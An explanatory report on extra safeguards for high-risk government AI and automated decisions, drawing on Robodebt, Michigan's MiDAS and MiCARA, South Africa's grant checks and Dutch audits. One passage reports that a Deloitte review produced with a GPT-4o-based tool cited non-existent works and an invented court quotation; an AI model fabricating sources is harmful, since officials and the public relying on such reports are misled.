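# Extra safeguards for high-risk government AI: independent inspection, double verification by experts, and pilot testing

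## What the three safeguards are and which errors each can catch

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to select benefit claims for investigation, advise on child protection and bail, match faces for the police and draft regulations. A use is high-risk if the output can seriously affect a person's rights, income, safety or liberty; United States federal policy calls such uses "high-impact". Agencies normally test these systems before launch, and governments, auditors and campaigners have proposed three further safeguards. Independent inspection is an examination by a body that did not build the system, does not run it and does not depend on those who do. Double verification requires two qualified people to each check an AI output before officials may act on it. In a pilot, an agency uses the system on a limited number of real cases, for a limited time, to decide whether to adopt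 it.

### From output to decision

A current example from welfare is Michigan's use of AI in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the federal program that helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food. The state's health department runs cases through the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) before approving them. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, by Blake, reports that the tool combines AI with fixed rules to look for possible errors and inconsistencies. The process has five steps: the tool receives data about a household, it produces a flag, an eligibility specialist reads the flag, the specialist decides the case, and the household may appeal. Nevada's software produces a risk score instead of a flag, so that workers can first review the cases most likely to contain errors, but the remaining steps are the same.

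An appeal can correct a mistake, but slowly. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes the case of Marie Noon, a Michigan woman who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state refused her in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, and she had to push back for months to get the mistake corrected.

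In regulation, the output is a text. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation plans to have Gemini, Google's language model, draft federal transport rules. Staff would correct each draft before the White House office that reviews regulations examines it. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the department also uses AI later in the process, to sort public comments on proposed rules and detect their sentiment. Here a lawsuit takes the place of an appeal, because US law requires agencies to give reasoned grounds for their rules.

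Asylum decisions are an example from law. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) lists them among the sensitive decisions in which AI can do serious harm. It interviewed people who build, sell and use high-risk systems and found that many do not know how to assess the risks systematically. If a country wrongly sends an asylum seeker back, that person may never get to use the last step of the path.

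Agencies tend to answer these concerns by pointing to the official responsible for the decision. Michigan's spokesperson told reporters that the specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision. That establishes who is responsible for the outcome, but it doesn't explain what justifies relying on the output, which Yorke (2026) calls an earlier question in *Beyond accuracy*.

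### What resembles the safeguards but is something else

Much of what is called inspection is internal review. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a careful example. A department assembles a team of its own leaders, engineers, lawyers and users. They list what could go wrong, score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact, and multiply the two scores. People who know the system well can find many problems this way, but they usually want the project to go ahead, and their own department decides how much risk to accept. An impact assessment is a written analysis, done before a system is used, of whom it may harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. It has the same weakness when the agency writes it alone.

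Vendor self-reporting is even further from inspection. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed copies of the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments gives AI vendors, and interviewed 19 people from the buying and selling sides. Agencies wanted the form for due diligence, but vendors often saw it as marketing or a low-risk chore, and their answers frequently lacked the detail on design and evaluation that a buyer would need. The coalition mainly reviews forms for completeness and hardly checks their accuracy. Kuehnert and colleagues still think the FactSheet is worth having as a way to start a conversation, which testing and third-party evaluation should continue.

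An inspector needs access as well as independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as third-party verification with deep, secure access to non-public information, though its proposal covers the companies that build the most advanced models, not public bodies. A public agency can best secure that access before it signs the contract. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency's system, recommends that agencies make documentation, operating data and evaluation results a condition of purchase.

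Double verification differs from a "human in the loop", which usually means one official who sees the output and can overrule it. That official is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026), which is about fraud examiners, treats this tendency as a predictable feature of how people decide under pressure. The OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security* reports that social workers in Serbia with too little training often left decisions about social assistance wholly to a semi-automated system, although its data were often wrong. The same danger arises when officials use AI for drafting. One employee who watched the Transportation Department's demonstration of Gemini gathered that the staff's future job would be to "proofread this machine product", and contributors to the Yale Journal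 on Regulation warn of rules that pass with only the most superficial human review.

Adding a second person helps only if that person really checks. In blind verification, the strict form of double verification, the second checker does not know what the first checker or the AI concluded. Austria's social insurance IT provider does something close to this with healthcare invoices. Its software regularly prompts staff to enter the data by hand, without the AI's suggestion, and then compares the two versions. The provider does this to measure the AI's accuracy, but the method would work as well for measuring a tired reviewer's accuracy.

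Running the AI a second time is no substitute for verification by experts. Yorke had eight set-ups of one OpenAI model, GPT-4o, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into policy topics. For 191 questions, all eight chose the same label, and it differed from the human coders' label. The humans may have been wrong in some of those cases, but the eight results are not independent checks because they came from the same model.

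Officials use the word "pilot" for several different exercises. A laboratory test runs the system on stored or invented cases. A shadow test runs it on real cases but keeps the output from affecting them. A pilot in the narrower sense shows officials the output and lets it affect real cases. A randomised trial is a pilot in which chance decides which cases or officials get the AI, so that the agency can attribute differences in outcome to it. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, describe how their tool for British planning offices moved from a proof of concept, run between April and July 2025, to a pilot that began that autumn in four local authorities of different kinds. Trained staff there use it for their daily document work and keep the final judgement. A shadow test would have been safer for applicants, but it could not have shown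 how planning officers behave once they see a suggestion on the screen. Ugale wants pilots and audits to examine that behaviour as well as the model's accuracy.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 200 are wrong. A model flags 70 per cent of the wrong claims and 10 per cent of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 140 | 60 | 200 |
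| Sound claims | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

The 980 sound claims with a flag are false positives, and the 60 wrong claims without one are false negatives. Only 140 of the 1,120 flags, or one in eight, are right. The model is still of some use, because an official who drew 1,120 claims at random would expect to find about 22 wrong ones. The harm starts when someone treats a flag as proof that a claim is wrong and stops the payment.

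A second checker can prevent that in individual cases. If one official, working alone, wrongly confirms a fifth of the false flags, 196 people with sound claims lose money. If a second official reviews those 196 files and errs just as often, but independently, the number falls to 39. The reduction is this large only if the two officials' errors are independent. If the second official knows the first one's conclusion and goes along with it, the number stays near 196. Even checkers who don't know each other's conclusions can share the same weak spots, as a later section shows with evidence from fingerprint examiners and radiologists. Requiring two officials to agree also lets more wrong claims through. If each official wrongly clears a tenth of the wrong claims, one official stops 126 of the 140, while a pair who must agree stops only 113.

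The 60 missed claims never reach either official because the model didn't flag them. Which cases people see can depend on technical settings that few of them know about. When Yorke applied one rule for sending uncertain outputs to human review, the rule selected 0.9 per cent of outputs under one set-up of the model and 41 per cent under another, partly because of how the software extracted the model's confidence score.

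A pilot can reveal poor performance in real use that honest laboratory tests hide. Developers often test on equal numbers of wrong and sound claims. Suppose a model flags 700 of 1,000 wrong claims and 100 of 1,000 sound ones, so that seven flags in eight are correct. If the model then screens 10,000 real claims, of which only one in fifty is wrong, the same error rates make seven flags in eight false. A pilot on ordinary claims shows this within weeks, provided that officials follow up the flags properly. To find the false negatives as well, the agency has to check a sample of the claims that the model passed. In this example, a tenth of them, 888 claims, would contain about six wrong ones.

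Unequal treatment also shows up only across many cases. If 2,000 of the 9,800 sound claims come from people who applied in a second language, the model might flag 500 of these (25 per cent) and 480 of the other 7,800 (about 6 per cent). The overall rate would still be 10 per cent. A pilot that records outcomes by group can reveal this pattern, which even a careful official could not see from a single file.

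Double verification and pilot testing both depend on the agency's own definition of an error. If the agency computes income by a method that the law does not allow, two officials who apply the method correctly will agree with each other, and a pilot that counts agreement with the method as success will appear to succeed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the next section examines, relied on such a method. Inspectors can check whether the method is lawful and the purpose legitimate if their mandate allows it, but inspectors hired only to verify accuracy statistics would miss the fault too. Inspectors also seldom see many individual files, and they examine a system as it stood on certain dates, so they can miss later changes.

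Inspectors should also check the targets that an agency sets itself. Under a new federal law, most American states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay up to 15 per cent of the benefits themselves. The rate covers overpayments and underpayments, but not eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, who are counted in a separate measure. A state could therefore improve its score while still turning away families that qualify.

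Michigan has published few of the figures needed to fill in the table above. A senior official told a state Senate subcommittee in March 2026 that MiCARA had done 17,500 reviews in three months, and he also mentioned $150,000 in potential errors. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) ties that sum to about 1,500 case reads, or $100 a case, while Blake ties it to all 17,500 reviews, or less than $9 each. In both calculations the errors are only potential, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly. Nevada has at least said that its system has led to no wrongful denials or delays, though this is the agency's own account.

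### Who asks for the safeguards, and what objectors say

The OECD argues for both outside scrutiny and small-scale testing. It says outside reviewers notice bias and misuse that internal teams overlook. As an example of testing, it cites Catalonia, which tried automated energy-poverty reports in three municipalities before extending them. Only five of the 22 EU countries in its survey reported regular audits of government AI, and only nine reported independent oversight. Of the 18 countries outside the EU, three reported regular audits and three reported independent oversight. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) counts only 29 countries with independent oversight bodies.

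Proposals differ on who should inspect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls internal audit "necessary but not sufficient" and would add oversight by existing American watchdogs, the Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general, with a central review for systems in areas such as policing, immigration and benefits. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells prefers a new independent authority to regulate how public bodies adopt digital technology, because existing regulators would bring their own biases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) asked for an "ecosystem of inspection", with access for vetted researchers. Campaign groups mostly press for evidence about particular systems. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan has requested records on MiCARA and asks, among other things, whether it makes more errors on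 complicated or second-language applications. Public Citizen objects to a planned federal tool for cutting regulations because it would leave human oversight to each agency's discretion. Fewer people advocate double verification in welfare; the EU's AI Act requires it mainly for identifying people by their faces or other bodily features.

The main objection is cost. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contracts. He was speaking of AI agents on government networks, and he would let them run alone only with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. If agencies can't provide one human reviewer, they can't provide the two that double verification requires. At the same event,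 Ajay Phogat, an adviser at the border agency, defended human control, arguing that whoever hands over a dangerous tool is still responsible for the consequences.

The extra work is less than that, at least for claims, because a second official need only check the flags that the first upholds. In the example there are 322 of these (196 false and 126 true), so the agency performs 1,442 checks instead of 1,120, an increase of 29 per cent. Blind checking takes more work because the agency has to mix in files that the first official cleared; otherwise the second could guess that the first had upheld every flag. Testing whether the checking works takes further resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments that require considerable resources, but a checklist would not detect an official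 who clicks "confirm" every time.

The other complaint is delay, and it has some force. A tool that catches paperwork mistakes early could get food aid to families sooner, and a long pilot postpones that. Even the British risk-management toolkit warns that fear of unknown risks can hold back adoption. At the Transportation Department, the general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted complete drafts ready for White House review within 30 days and said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica saw, "We want good enough." That standard may be acceptable for a routine notice. But the department also writes safety rules for aircraft and gas pipelines, and a mistake there could injure people before any court reviewed it. Since January 2025 the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 attorneys, which leaves fewer people to check what Gemini drafts.

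## Systems launched without effective checks: Robodebt, Michigan and South Africa

Welfare agencies in Australia, Michigan and South Africa automated decisions that could cost poor people their income, and none had a check strong enough to stop the system when it went wrong. All three systems worked mainly by matching records and applying fixed rules, so they were much simpler than the AI tools that agencies buy today. A royal commission, a state review and a court later examined the failures, which makes them unusually easy to study. The next section covers the similar Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the audits that followed.

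### How Robodebt made debts out of averages

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients reported fortnightly, while the tax office held annual figures. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the department spread a person's pay for the tax year evenly over the 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, or did not answer, the department demanded money back.

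Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, then loses her job and lives on a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Real pay per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| On benefit? | No | Yes |
| Apparent undeclared pay per fortnight | Not relevant | A$1,000 |

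Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she seems to have been overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights. The department would ask her to repay A$5,850, even though she owes nothing.

Averaging is accurate for a person whose pay is the same all year. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income had been regular. It works badly for casual workers and for students, whose academic year does not match the tax year, as the Royal Commission's expert on the subject explained on Austaxpolicy.

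Shifting the burden of proof onto welfare recipients did as much harm as the arithmetic. In earlier years, an official looked into the file when a person's tax and welfare records did not match. Under Robodebt, the mismatch was treated as evidence of a debt, and the person had to disprove it. Officials promoted the idea inside the department partly because it would spare third parties from supplying information. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, some people needed payslips from jobs they had left five or six years earlier.

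Robodebt involved no machine learning, only division that a clerk could have done on paper. It is still relevant to AI because the department treated an inference about a person as proof against them, at a scale clerks could not have managed. Machine-learning models also produce inferences, and their errors are harder to contest because someone given an unexplained risk score cannot redo the calculation, as a Robodebt recipient who understood the method could.

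### The legal advice and the 2015 pilot

Human Services had good evidence against the scheme before it started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses the findings of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that drew on internal documents and testimony and reported in July 2023. In 2014, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have been enough to rule out averaging as the only evidence of a debt.

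The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, had internal legal advice from 2014 that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 one of its officials strongly advised against the proposal. Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing", and the need for new legislation, from a draft brief for the minister. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March contained a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the two departments prepared that proposal.

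The pilot followed in May and June 2015, first with 1,000 recipients and then with 1,600. Staff ran it manually because the online platform did not exist yet. The main finding was that about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. In April 2015, a policy director had supported averaging only as a last resort, after the recipient had been able to declare the correct income for each fortnight. But people who did not respond would have their income averaged, so at this rate averaging would become the usual outcome.

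Nobody acted on this. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but an email from November 2015 records that Withnell, the general manager, stopped it from being sent. The timetable also left little time to learn from the pilot, since the full manual programme began on 1 July, directly after it. By counting replies, the pilot could show whether people answered letters, but not whether those who didn't answer owed money. To find that out, the department would have had to get payslips for a sample of them, which was the work the scheme was meant to avoid.

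The online version went live on 11 July 2016, and the department rolled it out widely from September. Two months is a short trial for a process in which a person receives a letter, has time to reply, gets a debt notice and only then can appeal. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had already told her supervisors in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. A year later she wrote to the head of the department, who, the Royal Commission found, failed to engage with her concerns.

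When public criticism grew, the department defended the scheme by saying that about 80 per cent of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 had resulted in a debt. Critics took this to mean a 20 per cent error rate. Both sides understated the errors, because the 80 per cent included debts that existed only because of averaging.

In early 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, had a manual step added before the system calculated a debt by averaging. This put a person back in the process, but that person still applied the same method.

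### Why the Ombudsman's investigation did not stop it

The Commonwealth Ombudsman is an independent office that investigates how federal agencies treat the public. It began investigating Robodebt on its own initiative in January 2017, when the scheme was in the news daily and Human Services had paused parts of it. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law and with policy. The scheme resumed and ran for another two and a half years.

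The two departments had deceived the Ombudsman. According to the Royal Commission's findings, quoted by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not mention the 2014 legal advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January. Her department later handed it over together with new, more favourable advice that a lawyer had written under pressure. The department claimed that Human Services had since revised its use of averaging, that new legislation was therefore no longer necessary, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. These claims were all false, and the department withheld the instructions given to the 2014 lawyer, which would have revealed this.

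The Ombudsman's office had the damaging advice, along with an explanation that made it look harmless. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four of the six people it investigated. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in a criminal court.

I think Robodebt holds useful lessons about inspection, because an inspector can choose methods that depend less on officials' honesty, even if one can argue that no safeguard would survive senior officials who are willing to lie.

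Recalculating a modest sample of debts from payslips would have repeated the comparison the department made in 2014, and nobody could have explained away the result in a note.

Other outsiders looked at the scheme in 2017 with even less effect. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that the government's Digital Transformation Agency got four days for a review it had expected to take four weeks, and asked the department not to present its work as an endorsement. Data61, a public research group, studied the accuracy of the tax data, but the Royal Commission found its report of limited use. The consultancy PwC prepared a critical report, but Human Services never took receipt of it. In January 2017, 18 months into the scheme, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on averaging, and the department had none of its own.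 The Royal Commission found that officials dropped his request because they feared the Ombudsman would learn the answer.

Robodebt ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. By then the department had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* puts the number who received debt notices at 526,000. The Royal Commission learned of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them.

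The government settled a class action in 2020, agreeing to refund more than A$720 million, drop about A$400 million in demands and pay A$112 million in compensation, or roughly A$280 a person (RNZ, 2025). The claimants appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Legal costs of up to A$13.5 million and administration costs of up to A$60 million are additional, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

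### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan removed officials from an even graver decision, whether a claimant had committed fraud. In October 2013, its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which could make that finding without anyone reviewing the file. Claimants who later sued in federal court described a process much like Robodebt's. They alleged that when a claimant's records conflicted with an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire with a short deadline, often through an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as fraud. They also alleged that it spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks in that quarter.

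The consequences were harsher in Michigan than in Australia. Michigan charged a penalty of four times the sum in question, the highest in the country, and collected it by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. Government Technology reported that some people faced charges of tens of thousands of dollars. Citing the agency's records, it also reported that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting the system decide alone.

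By then, MiDAS had produced 53,633 automatic fraud findings. The agency and the US Department of Labor reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a member of Congress who had asked for the inquiry, then called for a review of the rest. In January 2017 the state moved the agency's director to other work.

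The larger review ended in August 2017. It covered more than 62,000 cases, and the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 per cent, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The rate is lower than 93 per cent because this review took in a wider group of cases. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in the remaining 22,000 or so, of which about 44 per cent were wrong, still a dreadful error rate for accusations of fraud. The error rate was much lower where staff were involved, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case.

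Claimants could still owe money after a reversal, because the agency could withdraw the accusation of fraud and leave an ordinary overpayment standing. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim account, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reports that only 5 per cent of reversals were made because there had been no overpayment at all. The agency owed refunds in 13 per cent of reversals, and in many cases it had never collected the penalty.

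The 62,000 cases all concerned people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, so relying on appeals would have exposed none of the 44,000 false findings. The agency kept MiDAS but now requires a person to verify each fraud determination. This is a single check rather than double verification, and its value depends on how willing the official is to disagree with MiDAS. Later experiments on automation bias help to judge how willing officials are likely to be.

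### South Africa's grant checks

In South Africa, an automated check keeps some people from getting a benefit in the first place. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to working-age adults with almost no income. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). The South African Social Security Agency has taken applications only online. It checks each applicant against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and asks the banks how much money reached the applicant's account that month. It refuses applicants who received more than R624. If the database and bank records conflict, it uses the bank's figure.

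An unemployed man could lose his grant for a month because his sister sent him R700 to buy school shoes and a bus ticket for her son, who lives with him. The bank check would count the money as income. He could appeal, but the regulations would not allow him to submit new evidence, such as a message from his sister explaining the payment.

On 23 January 2025, the High Court in Pretoria ruled on a challenge by the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) declared both the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional and invalid. Both sides had accepted that the databases were unreliable because the government did not update them regularly, and Twala thought it absurd to make applicants responsible for correcting them. He objected to the bank check because it could not show what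 a deposit was for. The agency had called that check a blunt instrument in its own reports. Twala held that income means money that a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He also ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices and to allow new evidence on appeal.

The Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means available for a grant on this scale, and argued that appeals could correct mistaken refusals. A programme with millions of applicants does need some automatic screening, but Twala concluded that the state was using the checks to keep the number of recipients down and save money. The government estimated that 18.3 million people were eligible but budgeted for 10.5 million at most. Whether South Africa can afford more recipients is a fair question, and the Treasury has since put the cost of expansion at up to R139 billion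 a year, according to allAfrica's *South Africa*. A government can limit the grant openly by changing who qualifies, whereas an inaccurate check limits it by chance, refusing people who meet the rules.

The number of eligible people the checks excluded is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 report's estimate that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible claimants, about 35 per cent, were wrongly rejected, but that report predates the current rules. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April as new regulations took effect. Those regulations also lowered the income limit, so the checks cannot account for the whole drop.

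A proper pilot could have estimated, at little expense, what share of refusals were wrongful. Having two officials check every file was impractical for a grant of R370, but they could have investigated 1,000 refusals drawn at random, enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* argues more broadly that automated grant administration without safeguards can harm and discriminate against people.

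The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, and its judges asked whether people who cannot afford a mobile phone should have to apply online. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, as Damons reported, and the delay is also holding up the basic income support policy that is supposed to replace the grant.

### What Australia did next

Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider setting up a body, or extending an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also recommended that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, that departments be legally required to assist the Ombudsman, and that the Ombudsman have stronger powers to obtain information. According to Services Australia, the government accepted 56 recommendations in November 2023,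 some only in principle.

The proposal for an audit body has two weaknesses. The commission recommended only that the government "consider" it, so the government could accept the recommendation without creating the body. The commission also listed technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability as matters to audit, but not lawfulness, which was Robodebt's central defect. Separate recommendations cover legal advice on new budget proposals, but they would not catch a system that stops complying with the law after Cabinet has approved it.

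From late 2024, 21 Australian federal agencies piloted a safeguard, a draft framework for assessing the impact of their AI projects. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, agencies reported 43 assessments. Twenty-two ended after a short first stage because the agency had rated the project low-risk, 14 went further, and agencies did not specify whether the other seven did. Only two projects had a high-risk rating. Feedback was fairly good. Nearly 60 per cent of the 23 survey respondents rated the process useful, and about two in five reported that it had led to changes in the project.

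The parts most relevant to high-risk use went almost untested. None of the 14 longer assessments was complete when the pilot ended after three months, and none had got through the legal review. The Digital Transformation Agency nevertheless concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence for a central mechanism for independent oversight of high-risk projects, since it included only two. The agency acknowledged the limits of its data and left room to revisit the question, but a pilot with two high-risk cases could hardly have produced evidence either way. The participating agencies had also rated their own projects, and the Digital Transformation Agency suspected that some had marked risky projects as low-risk because they did not understand the risks.

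Australia's employment department later hired the consultancy Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte's July 2025 report made serious criticisms, including that the department could not properly trace the system's rules back to the legislation. But it also cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment on Robodebt. Chris Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. In a corrected version that October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

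The department maintained that the findings and recommendations stood, and the report's criticism of the system may well be right. But a reader who finds invented sources in a report has to check the rest of it, and most jobseekers and members of parliament cannot do that. Neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department that paid for the work had caught the mistakes. Rudge could catch them because the department had published the report, whereas PwC's critical 2017 report on Robodebt never reached the client.

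## Outside audits of government algorithms in the Netherlands and beyond

In 2012 the Dutch tax authority demanded that Chermaine Leysner repay childcare allowance going back to 2008. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) counts her among the tens of thousands of victims of the childcare benefits scandal. The authority penalised families on suspicion of fraud alone, and many of those it pushed into poverty had low incomes or belonged to ethnic minorities. In 2019 it emerged that the authority had used a self-learning algorithm to build risk profiles.

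According to *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the authority's benefits department used the model from April 2013 to select the applications most likely to contain errors, as many as its staff had time to check. The model took nationality into account, which the Dutch data protection authority ruled discriminatory. The department stopped using it in July 2020 because it had not properly described the privacy risks or how it would limit them. Leysner's letter arrived the year before the model came into use, so the model can't explain all of the harm. An inspector who looked only at the model would have missed how officials treated people they suspected.

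In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled against the System Risk Indication (SyRI), which combined records from several public bodies to detect possible welfare fraud. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, the court found that the legislation behind SyRI infringed privacy unacceptably. Such a ruling can end a system, but only if somebody sues, and this one concerned the legislation rather than how often SyRI was wrong.

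### How the Court of Audit tested nine systems

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out its policies. In 2021 it surveyed the algorithms that ministries used and wrote a set of basic requirements for them, because the government had no common set. A year later it checked nine systems against these requirements.

The Court looked for systems with a large effect on people or businesses, and for those it thought most likely to go wrong. It also wanted a spread of policy areas and technologies. Every system had to be in use, which ruled out pilots. Because it had looked for high-risk systems, the Court warned readers not to draw conclusions about the government as a whole.

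| Organisation | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic offences to names and addresses | Passed |
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for Covid-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
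| Benefits department | Assesses housing benefit applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Judges the quality of passport photos | Failed on several counts |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreigner is already registered | Failed on several counts |
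| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | Failed on several counts |

The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, with ethical questions in all four areas. Some of its questions could apply to any office software, such as whether departing employees promptly lose access. Others are specific to algorithms, including whether the agency compares the system's inputs with its outputs so that no one's application is lost, whether it has checked that the data contain no unwanted bias, and whether it reconsiders the risks at fixed intervals.

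Agencies had to explain how they limited each risk and supply documents to prove it. The auditors also held interviews. At least two auditors rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the whole team then compared the ratings across systems. Agencies could comment on the draft and send more evidence. An ineffective safeguard counted as a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced that risk, and a single high risk on a key point was enough for a system to fail.

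All three systems that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. The most common fault, found at six organisations, was not knowing whether only the right staff could see the data or change the algorithm. This could have serious consequences, because someone could change the rules for a benefit without anyone noticing. The system that contains the housing benefit rules calculates €15.8 billion a year in various benefits for 5.7 million households, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

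The identity office had outsourced its passport photo software under a contract without clear terms about the algorithm. It could not tell which features of a photo the software used, and had no means of finding out whether the software rejected photos of people from some countries more often. The police system learned from past crime data. Officers will have recorded more crime in neighbourhoods they patrolled heavily, and a forecast based on those records may send them back there. The police had not checked for this.

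The audit tested how well agencies controlled their risks, not how often their systems were wrong, so a pass in the table is evidence of good management rather than of correct decisions. Where an agency had run no bias checks, the Algemene Rekenkamer could only report that it was unable to rule bias out. In the Covid-19 support scheme, the model never rejected a business by itself, since an official had to do that. But the agency had no recorded analysis of the differences between applications and awards, so it remained unclear whether it had refused the right businesses.

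### What the agencies did next

After the audit, the state secretary for digitisation asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether it was responsible to keep using the six systems. Based on their assessments, she concluded that it was, for the time being. The response to an independent inspection therefore rested on an internal review. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the replies of the police and the migration service particularly worrying, because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions.

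The government defended the police in answers to members of parliament. In June, it argued that the forecasting system relied on data that did not depend on the police's own activity, which limits how far the system can amplify their prejudices (Tweede Kamer, 2022). It later objected that the Court had marked the police down under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), although a separate Dutch law governs police data (Tweede Kamer, 2022). Under that law, the police had concluded that they did not need a privacy impact assessment. The legal objection deserved an answer, because an auditor who applies the wrong law can fail a system unfairly. The argument about the data is weaker, because it only gives a reason to expect little bias, when the bias could have been measured.

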